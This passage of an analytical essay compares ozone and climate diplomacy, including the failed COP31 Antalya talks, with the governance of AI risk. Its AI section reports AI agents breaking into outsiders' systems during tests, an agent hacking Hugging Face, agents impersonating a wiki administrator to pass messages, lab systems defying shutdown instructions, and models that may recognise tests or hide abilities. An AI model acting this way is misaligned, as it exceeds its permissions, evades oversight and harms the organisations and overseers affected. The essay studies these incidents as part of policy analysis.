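| Offshore wind | about $211 | $78 | 63% |

Large batteries became cheaper even faster, with installation costs falling by 93% between 2010 and 2024.

According to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026), more than 90% of the large renewable projects that began operating in 2025 produced electricity at a lower cost than the cheapest new fossil plant in their market. A shortage of gas turbines also roughly doubled the cost of building a gas plant in the United States, and electricity from a new gas plant costs close to $100 per megawatt-hour in Italy, Germany and Japan.

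These comparisons cover only new plants. The owner of an existing coal plant has already paid for it, and will keep running it as long as the electricity sells for more than the fuel and upkeep cost. A solar farm therefore has to be much cheaper to displace an existing coal plant than to beat a new one.

The rapid fall in prices may also be over. Solar power cost the same in 2025 as in 2024. Competition among Chinese manufacturers had already pushed the price of equipment close to the cost of making it, and investment in clean-technology factories halved between 2023 and the end of 2025. IRENA expects costs to keep falling until 2035, but far more slowly.

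### Storage, grids and interest rates

Levelised costs do not include the cost of supplying electricity when the sun is down or the wind is still. The research group Ember estimated in late 2025 that storing electricity in a large battery costs about $65 per megawatt-hour. If a solar farm stores half its output, this adds about $33 to its average cost per megawatt-hour, bringing the total to $77. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’* (2026) reports IRENA's finding that combinations of solar, wind and storage can now compete with fossil fuels around the clock in sunny or windy places.

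Longer gaps in wind and solar power are harder to fill with batteries. A battery used every day spreads its cost over thousands of uses, but one kept for a dark, windless week in winter may run only a few times a year, so each use costs much more.

New wind and solar farms also need power lines. GreentechLead's *Renewables retain cost edge over fossil fuels, saving $57 bn in 2024* describes permit delays and slow grid connections as a growing part of project costs, especially in G20 countries and emerging markets, where grid investment has lagged behind the growth of renewables.

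Poor countries have the further disadvantage of higher interest rates. A solar farm needs no fuel, so nearly all of its cost comes at the start, and the owner usually has to borrow. Repaying $1 million over 25 years takes about $64,000 a year at 4% interest and $128,000 at 12%. Electricity from the same panels can therefore cost twice as much where interest rates are high.

### Sectors without a cheap substitute

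Power stations and heating plants produce only about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Cheap electricity can also replace petrol in cars and gas in home heating, but it does much less to reduce emissions from four other sources.

| Sector | Why it emits | Main alternative | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Most producers use coal to remove oxygen from iron ore | Hydrogen, made with clean electricity | Steel costs perhaps 10 to 50% more |
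| Cement | Limestone gives off carbon dioxide when heated | Capturing the gas and burying it | Adds more than half to the cost; the first full-scale plant opened in Norway in 2025 |
| Aviation | Jet fuel; batteries are too heavy for long flights | Fuel from waste oils, or from hydrogen and captured carbon | Cost two to five times as much as jet fuel before oil prices rose in 2026 |
| Farming | Cattle and rice fields give off methane, fertilised soil nitrous oxide | Feed additives, more careful use of fertiliser, less meat | Additives cut a dairy cow's methane by only about 30% |

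Countries reached agreement on CFCs even though the substitutes were expensive. CFCs were only a small part of the price of most finished products, and clean steel is similar. A car contains about 900 kilograms of steel, worth perhaps $700, so a 50% increase in the price of steel would add around $350 to the price of the car. Few buyers would notice, but if only one steelmaker switched to clean steel, it would lose customers to cheaper competitors.

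A treaty could solve this problem by applying the same rule to all steelmakers. The European Union has instead acted alone, charging for the carbon in imports of steel, cement and several other products since January 2026. The charge resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, except that other countries never agreed to it, and many developing countries consider it protectionist.

### What governments agreed as prices fell

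| Year | Conference | Outcome on fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Paris | The agreement does not mention them |
| 2021 | Glasgow | Parties call for a "phasedown" of coal power without carbon capture |
| 2023 | Dubai | Parties call for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems, and for three times as much renewable capacity by 2030 |
| 2025 | Belém | No consensus on a plan to carry out the Dubai decision |
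| 2026 | Antalya | No overall agreement |

Until 2023, the record fits the prediction fairly well, since the language became stronger as solar power became cheaper. Governments moved closer to agreement on a target, but none of these texts set out how much fossil fuel each country had to give up, or by when. After 2023, governments could no longer agree even on the target, although clean electricity was as cheap as it had ever been.

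The order of events also differs from the ozone case, where most research on CFC substitutes followed the treaty. Governments such as Germany's and China's subsidised solar power for their own reasons and prices fell, but no binding treaty followed.

### The Antalya pact

Turkey presided over COP31 in November 2026, and Australia led the negotiations. Both countries wanted a "cover decision", a political text that sums up a conference, and called it the Antalya Pact.

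The draft described the danger in strong terms. *COP31 ends with no major deal, divisions over fossil fuels and climate* (Das, 2026) reports that it reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal, acknowledged that temperatures would probably exceed it in the coming years, and warned that the remaining carbon budget was shrinking rapidly. The draft also included two ambitions for 2035, which were to raise electricity's share of final energy (the energy that people and companies buy) to 35% and to capture billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

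The draft did not mention fossil fuels directly. But it recalled the whole Dubai decision, according to Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. A government could therefore argue that the commitment to move away from fossil fuels still stood, but voters reading the draft would not see it stated.

Its promises of money were also vague. Developed countries would triple their finance for adaptation (protecting people from the effects of warming) by 2035, but the draft gave no starting amount. The presidencies had dropped a proposal for at least $120 billion a year.

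Murat Kurum, the Turkish president of the conference, introduced the pact at the final session on 22 November. The EU asked to speak almost immediately, and Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, rejected the text on its behalf. The UK, Panama, Norway and several island states also opposed or criticised it. Many developing countries disliked the sections on finance and trade but were prepared to accept the pact.

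The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), by the political scientist Jen Iris Allan, describes the session from inside the hall. Kurum interrupted Ghana's environment minister about a minute into a statement for the African Group, which represents 54 countries. The minister later resumed and blamed the weak text on rich countries' failure to pay. While the Arab Group was speaking, the EU delegation walked out to talk to reporters. Allan thinks this is why the dispute over fossil fuels received far more attention than the dispute over money.

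Allan also corrects the widely reported claim that about 130 countries rejected the pact. Those countries had signed a letter asking for the outcome to reflect the Dubai commitment. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) counts at least 32 countries that rejected the pact, presumably including each of the EU's 27 members.

The conference did agree on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Delegates adopted guidance on carbon markets, extended a programme on helping workers and regions that depend on fossil fuels, and approved a new work programme on climate finance. None of these decisions requires a country to burn less coal, oil or gas.

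### Who caused the failure

Participants blame different parties:

- **Saudi Arabia.** Negotiators from five regions told Volcovici and McFarlane (2026), in *Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal*, that Saudi officials led the resistance to language on fossil fuels and had unusually good access to the presidencies. Turkey denied favouring anyone.
- **The EU.** Chatterjee and Kung report that the EU threatened to reject any text without a plan for leaving fossil fuels, although groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support the plan.
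- **The EU, but over trade.** Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade.
- **Rich countries in general.** The African Group complained mainly about unpaid promises of finance.

The Turkish account would change the story most, because it implies that fossil fuels were no longer the last obstacle. But it comes from unnamed officials with an interest in showing that their compromise nearly succeeded, and the published draft still lacked the reference. Chatterjee and Kung also rely on unnamed sources. They reach their count of more than 100 countries by adding up whole negotiating groups, even though some members of those groups were publicly demanding action on fossil fuels.

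The EU's position was less consistent than O'Brien's speech suggested. Gharde and Larkin (2026), in *Six days to home from COP31*, note that in 2025 the EU said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy, including oil and gas. This helps explain why African delegates were unimpressed by the EU's moral argument, though it does not show that the EU was insincere about a gradual transition.

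Saudi Arabia and its allies seem to have kept fossil fuels out of the draft, and the EU and its allies then chose to have no pact rather than a weak one. Better promises of money might have won the African Group's active support, but they would not have settled the disagreement over fossil fuels. Governments did not dispute the science and were ready to sign a sentence about exceeding 1.5°C, but they could not agree to name fossil fuels as the main cause.

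Cheap clean energy would not have settled the argument about adaptation either, because some countries need sea walls and irrigation whatever solar panels cost.

### The 35% electricity target

About 80 countries endorsed the electricity target separately, in a voluntary pledge that Turkey launched on 10 November. Electricity's share of final energy is now about 23%. Joule Post's *COP31 35-by-35 Pledge Aims for 35% Electricity by 2035* (2026) reports an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that current policies would raise it to only 28% by 2035. To reach 35%, the share would have to grow about four times as fast as it has since 2010.

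Carbon Brief traces the target to a May 2026 IRENA report on "transitioning away from fossil fuels", a phrase that negotiators could not agree to put in the pact. A country can meet the target with electricity from coal. An earlier draft linked the target to tripling renewable capacity, but Das reports that the final version did not.

The pledge shows that many governments will promise more clean energy without promising less fossil fuel. The Montreal Protocol instead limited CFCs and left companies to find substitutes, so a country could not comply just by adding substitutes.

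### Expensive substitutes as the obstacle

One explanation for the weak commitments is that clean technology is still too expensive outside the power sector. A government with a large steel industry or many cattle farmers cannot promise to eliminate emissions without accepting high costs, and a government that borrows at 12% benefits less from cheap solar panels. India's emissions, for example, will rise by about 4.4% in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

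This explains why countries set weak targets for their total emissions better than it explains the dispute in Antalya. The Dubai wording applies to energy systems, where substitutes are cheapest. Saudi Arabia led the opposition to that wording, even though it has intense sunshine, cheap finance and some of the lowest solar prices in the world.

### Owners of fossil fuels as the obstacle

Even a free substitute would harm the owners of the product it replaces. A stranded asset is a mine, oil field or power station that loses its value earlier than its owner expected. In 2018, Jean-François Mercure and colleagues estimated that stranded fossil fuel assets could destroy $1 trillion to $4 trillion of wealth worldwide. Importers such as China and the EU would gain overall, while Russia, the United States and Canada would lose. Part of the loss would occur without any new climate policy, because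 of technology that was already spreading.

Exporters therefore have a motive to resist a treaty even if they cannot stop the technology, because delaying the decline by ten years lets them sell oil for ten more years.

The ozone negotiators had a much easier task because CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business and the company expected to sell the replacements. Oil, by contrast, provides about 60% of the Saudi government's revenue, and a solar farm in India cannot replace that income. Side payments to oil producers would also have to be far larger than those under the ozone treaty. Its Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, less than the Saudi government earns from oil in a day.

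Stranded assets are the most convincing explanation for the resistance to naming fossil fuels. They explain less about why many developing countries that export little or no oil also declined to support the plan, since these countries complained about finance, trade and the lack of consultation. Domestic losers, such as coal regions, may matter in some of these countries.

### Progress without a treaty

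A more optimistic view is that weak commitments now matter less, because a country that saves money by building solar farms has reason to build them without a treaty, even if it ignores the climate. The same is true in the ten-country model when cuts are cheap enough.

The world added more than 690 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, about a fifth more than it added the year before. IRENA found that China accounted for nearly two-thirds of the new solar capacity and three-quarters of the new wind capacity. In early 2026, war closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil and gas from the Persian Gulf. Fuel prices soared in Asia and Europe, which gave importers another reason to switch to clean energy quickly. The head of the IEA told Evans (2026), in *IEA*, that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification, despite the failure in Antalya.

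The effect on emissions is visible but small. The Global Carbon Project expects carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may not fall. Most of the expected fall comes from oil, which the war made scarce, while emissions from coal are still rising. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are covering two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. They would have to cover more than the full increase for fossil fuel use to fall steadily.

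The IEA thinks emissions may have peaked in 2025 but still expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Renewables would not become the largest source of energy until the early 2040s. Clean energy has made the worst outcomes less likely, but without stricter policies it will replace fossil fuels too slowly to meet the goals governments set in Paris.

### Data that would distinguish the explanations

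| Main explanation | Emissions we would expect | Investment we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes are too expensive | Fall in electricity and cars, but not in steel, cement, aviation or farming | Plenty for solar and wind, little for clean steel or jet fuel |
| Fossil fuel owners resist | Fall more slowly where owners have political power, even if clean energy is cheap there | Continued spending on fossil fuels that depends on subsidies or protection from cheaper rivals |
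| Technology makes treaties less important | Fall for several years, including when oil is cheap | Money moves from fossil fuels to clean energy without new pledges |

Investment has moved in the direction the optimists predict. According to EcoPolitic's *More than 90% of new RES capacities are now cheaper than fossil*, the world spent about $2 trillion on clean energy in 2024 but still spent about $1.2 trillion on fossil fuels. Some of the fossil fuel money only replaces output from ageing oil fields, so the total cannot show how much of it reflects political protection.

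The emissions data do not yet clearly favour one explanation. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions in 2026 to fall by 1.5% in the EU, 1.3% in the United States and 0.9% in China. The EU and China import much of their fuel, but the United States is the world's largest producer of oil and gas. The US decline also follows an unusual rise in coal use the year before. Glen Peters, a researcher on the project, does not regard a single year's fall as a peak unless lasting changes in the energy system caused it. The years after the Hormuz crisis will be a better test, because cheaper oil would remove one temporary reason for using less of it.

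## How far there is agreement that AI is dangerous

The governments that failed to agree in Antalya at least accepted the same climate science. Experts on AI agree much less, and how much depends on the danger. The table applies the three parts of hazard consensus to four of the most discussed dangers.

| Danger | Does it exist? | What causes it? | How serious is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms already occurring, such as fake sexual images | Yes | Clear for fake images, disputed for lost jobs | Disputed |
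| Cyberattacks that use AI | Yes | Agreed | Disputed, because defenders use the same tools |
| Biological weapons made with AI's help | Probably | Agreed in outline | Very uncertain |
| Loss of human control over AI | Disputed | Several competing theories | Estimates run from far below 1% to near certainty of catastrophe |

### Harms that have already occurred

In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists and other experts, published a preliminary report describing several harms people can already observe. AI-generated sexual images of children and fake sexual images of women now circulate more often. The panel also links severe mental health crises, including deaths, to chatbots that flatter users and agree with whatever they believe.

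Hardly anyone doubts that these things happen, but it is often harder to show that AI caused them. A family that sues over a suicide has to show that the chatbot contributed to it. Studies of AI's effect on jobs conflict. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The UN panel takes this difference as evidence that institutions matter, though the two studies also looked at different groups of workers.

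Incident counts are no better a measure of total harm. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by one researcher in Beijing and another in Cambridge, cites a rise from about 400 recorded incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from an OECD database that relies on news reports, so part of the increase may only reflect more journalists writing about AI.

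### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Experts agree most about cyberattacks, because they can test what AI models can do. In spring 2026, a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

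Mozilla's figure is good news for Firefox users, but an attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws. The UN panel takes no position on whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A large software company can fix its products within days, while a hospital may run old software that nobody maintains.

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. According to the UN panel, AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to make a dangerous organism, but scientists don't understand well how large this risk is or when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

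In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but tests showed that a model had already done so. By their own estimates, the risk had therefore already risen fivefold. They also thought that safeguards could bring it back down to about 0.4%.

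These numbers are informed guesses, since there is no record of such attacks from which to calculate them. AI companies have some more direct evidence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the company has had concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and has blocked possible attempts to misuse them for bioweapons (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Publishing the details could help future attackers, so outsiders mostly have to take the company's word.

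### Loss of human control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. The UN panel states that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It gives no probability that this will end in catastrophe.

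Several incidents in 2026 took the discussion beyond laboratory experiments. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in August that it would slow its development of new models after an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during security tests. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it online.

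People who accept these facts still disagree about what caused the incidents. Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were best understood as the result of the faulty setup, not as evidence that the models had bad goals. It later backed away from this explanation. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that calling software "rogue" treats it as a person and hides more important issues, although he too finds the incidents worrying. In one incident, OpenAI's agents used an old German wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator.

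Better security should prevent the next failure if these were ordinary security failures, but if models trained to complete tasks tend to ignore limits on how they do it, security will work only until a model is good enough to get around it. Researchers cannot easily find out which is true. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this danger "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

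### What surveys of experts measure

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. Inability to control AI is only one way that AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Many of the answers must therefore have been rough guesses.

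A median is the middle answer, and it doesn't show how far apart the others are. Suppose all ten members of one group answer 5%, while in another group four answer 0.1%, two answer 5% and four answer 50%. Both groups have a median of 5%, but the average in the second is 21%, and eight of its ten members would reject the median as badly wrong. In the real survey, the averages were between 14 and 19%, depending on the wording, so a minority of respondents must have given much higher answers than the rest.

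The IPCC's percentages are a different kind of number, because a team of authors reviews the published evidence and settles on one figure together.

Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Studying the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to study them.

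The Pew Research Center (2025) compared the views of 1,013 AI experts in the United States with those of the American public. It found that 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. This differs from climate change, where scientists had to convince the public that there was a problem. However, the experts Pew reached do not necessarily represent the whole field.

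Forecasters also disagree about the danger. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. However, the people who did better on short-term questions did not share a view about extinction, so we cannot use short-term accuracy to decide between the groups.

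All of these surveys took place before the incidents of 2026. Cotra writes that the incidents, together with the pace of progress, have convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that loss of control is an urgent risk. The older figures may therefore understate how worried experts are now.

### AI as an ordinary technology

The best-known case against expecting a catastrophe is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do expect AI to change a great deal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

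1. A new ability in a laboratory changes little until companies build products around it and people reorganise their work to use them.
2. This takes decades, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous.
3. In the meantime, people can discover what goes wrong and correct it.
4. The harm a system can do depends on the power people give it as well as on its intelligence. Limited access, monitoring and emergency stops can therefore work even if the model itself is untrustworthy.

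Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to derive it.

Much of the evidence fits their account. Danish employment has hardly changed, and Anthropic could have prevented its four incidents by checking that the tests were offline. They are less convincing on speed. The UN panel points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is not the same as letting it run a power station, but AI companies are already using AI to develop more AI, and no cautious hospital or regulator slows them down in their own laboratories.

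Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that people misuse AI or that it already does harm. Their main disagreement with more worried researchers is about whether the danger of losing control of AI exists in the form those researchers fear.

### Two international assessments

The International AI Safety Report and a UN panel both try to record what experts agree on. The report grew out of the first global summit on AI safety, in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025.

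The International AI Safety Report reflects agreement among its contributors that criminals and groups linked to governments are using AI in cyberattacks. They also agree that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. The report says that today's systems lack the abilities needed to cause a loss of control but are improving, and that experts differ widely on how likely such a loss is.

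The UN panel agrees that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed its report with the words "the science is here" (UN News, 2026), but the panel still lacks the evidence to draw confident conclusions on some of the most important points, including jobs, productivity, biological misuse by private groups and how well existing rules work. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

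| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the text | Scientists, and governments for the summary | Independent experts, whom a panel of government nominees advises | 40 members acting in a personal capacity |
| What governments approve | The summary, line by line | None of the text | None of the text, though the General Assembly appointed the members |
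| What counts as agreement | No government objects | The writers decide | "Broad consensus"; no member has to endorse every point |
| US government | Stopped taking part | Declined to back the second edition | Voted against appointing the members |

About 30 countries, including China and the UK, backed the International AI Safety Report, and the General Assembly appointed the UN panel by 117 votes to 2. But backing a report is a much weaker commitment than approving its text line by line. No delegation could delete an inconvenient graph, as several did in 2014 with IPCC graphs that grouped countries by income. However, governments can ignore the findings without contradicting anything they have signed.

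The two assessments are also less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel often cites the International AI Safety Report. The General Assembly has barred the UN panel from covering military uses of AI, so its report omits one of the main reasons governments might fear each other's AI.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

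METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how risky they are. In October 2026, three of its researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less faith in the safeguards and the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

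These judgements are consistent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a test catches half of such models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls only to about 5% (0.05 / 0.95). If the test caught 95% of such models, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. A company with a weak test can therefore report a clean result every time and learn little from it.

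Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic thinks, and may recognise more often that they are being tested. Anthropic had also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

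Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much better access for a second project, on how far AI is speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

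Readers cannot check that conclusion for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, all had the same published assessment, which Benedick considered a prerequisite for a deal.

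### What governments have said

| Summit | Who endorsed the main statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, UK, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Severe risks, such as help with biological weapons and evasion of human oversight |
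| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the UK | Mostly access, sustainability and inclusion |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Mostly economic benefits and wider access |

Over these four summits, the number of supporters rose and the warnings became weaker. At Bletchley, governments agreed only that catastrophic harm was possible. They did not say how likely it was, and no assessment comparable to the IPCC's yet existed to support their statement. In Paris, the United States and Britain both declined to sign, but their refusals reflected different opinions of the danger. US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, while the British government declined partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security.

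China's government has continued to treat loss of control over AI as a real risk. Its official safety framework includes guidelines to address that risk, according to the World Internet Conference, but their inclusion does not show how likely Chinese leaders think loss of control is.

American statements changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, the president dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). That month, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI" that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

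On 4 October, Trump announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

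Trump thus went from denying the danger to acknowledging some of it in about two months, while still resisting most of the remedy. As with American climate policy, the change may not last. The British government has gone further. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. No group of governments that includes both the United States and China has endorsed such a specific warning.

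### Looking for an equivalent of the ozone hole

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists disagreement about the risks as one difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, whereas experts had to predict much of the harm from ozone depletion and climate change. Those two problems are therefore closer comparisons for AI, but AI differs from them in three ways.

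There is no agreed quantity for measuring the danger of AI. Scientists could track ozone over Halley Bay or carbon dioxide in the air and compare it with earlier decades. The nearest equivalent for AI is the length of the software tasks that models can complete, which one study cited by the UN panel found to be doubling every four to seven months. This measures ability, and a more able model is not necessarily more dangerous.

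No one has observed an AI catastrophe, just as no one had observed global ozone loss in 1987. But the ozone models agreed on the basic mechanism, and chemists could study it in a laboratory. AI researchers have no comparably well-established theory that predicts when a more capable system will escape control.

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. European CFC producers used scientific uncertainty to argue for delay, whereas the heads of several AI companies say their own products could be catastrophic. We would normally give extra weight to a warning that could cost the speaker money, but these warnings also advertise how powerful the products are. Companies also have an interest in playing down particular accidents, as Anthropic's letter to Congress suggests.

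In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for observations that might bring together people worried about AI and sceptics. It had 11 people from each side spend weeks examining each other's arguments. The most useful test they found was whether, by 2030, an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

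A real event might be more persuasive than these participants expected. Scientists could measure the ozone hole, confirm it independently and trace it to its cause while there was still time to act. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agent that escaped from a correctly configured system and resisted attempts to stop it, leaving records that independent investigators could read. The incidents of 2026 made OpenAI slow down, but the faulty setup in Anthropic's tests gave sceptics a simpler explanation. A biological attack would be more shocking, but it could kill thousands of people before it persuaded anyone, and investigators might never prove that AI had helped.

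Researchers could also at first miss evidence that AI is dangerous, as they did with ozone when satellite computers rejected the low readings over Antarctica. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of unauthorised access and reported three. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only while collecting more transcripts to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

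## Who would have to act on AI, at what cost, and which gap is larger

Anthropic, which found those four break-ins in its own records, is one of perhaps a dozen companies that can train the most advanced AI models. A limit on such models would directly affect far fewer businesses than a limit on carbon dioxide. But these companies expect to earn enormous sums from AI, and governments expect it to make their countries richer and better armed, so both have strong reasons not to act.

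### The companies and countries that would have to act

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most of them rely on the same few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the training chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

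AI is much closer to ozone than to climate in how few parties would have to act. In 1986, five companies made all the CFCs produced in the United States. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts the billions of people who emit greenhouse gases with a handful of AI companies and "a dozen or two states that matter", and suggests that AI may be the more tractable problem.

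The number of parties that would have to act on AI may not stay small. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $16 million in four years. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a government cannot recall it, so it has no equivalent of closing its CFC factories.

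Neither the United States nor China could limit frontier AI alone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If only the United States stopped, Chinese companies might catch up in less than a year, though perhaps more slowly if they had been learning from American models.

### What slowing down would cost

AI companies would lose revenue. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure covers everything AI might compete for, so it is more a sales pitch than a forecast, but it suggests how much the company would have to give up.

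Everyone else would lose some of AI's benefits, or get them later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The climate campaigner points out that nobody promised such cures from fossil fuels. Restraint is therefore harder to argue for with AI.

Forecasts of what AI will add to output give a rough idea of the economic cost of a pause. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that it would raise American output by only about 1%. Postponing a 7% gain by a year costs about 7% of one year's output. For the United States that would be roughly $2.2 trillion, or $0.3 trillion on Acemoglu's forecast. Both forecasts are older than today's models and may be too low. But people could keep using existing models during a pause,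 so they would not lose the whole gain.

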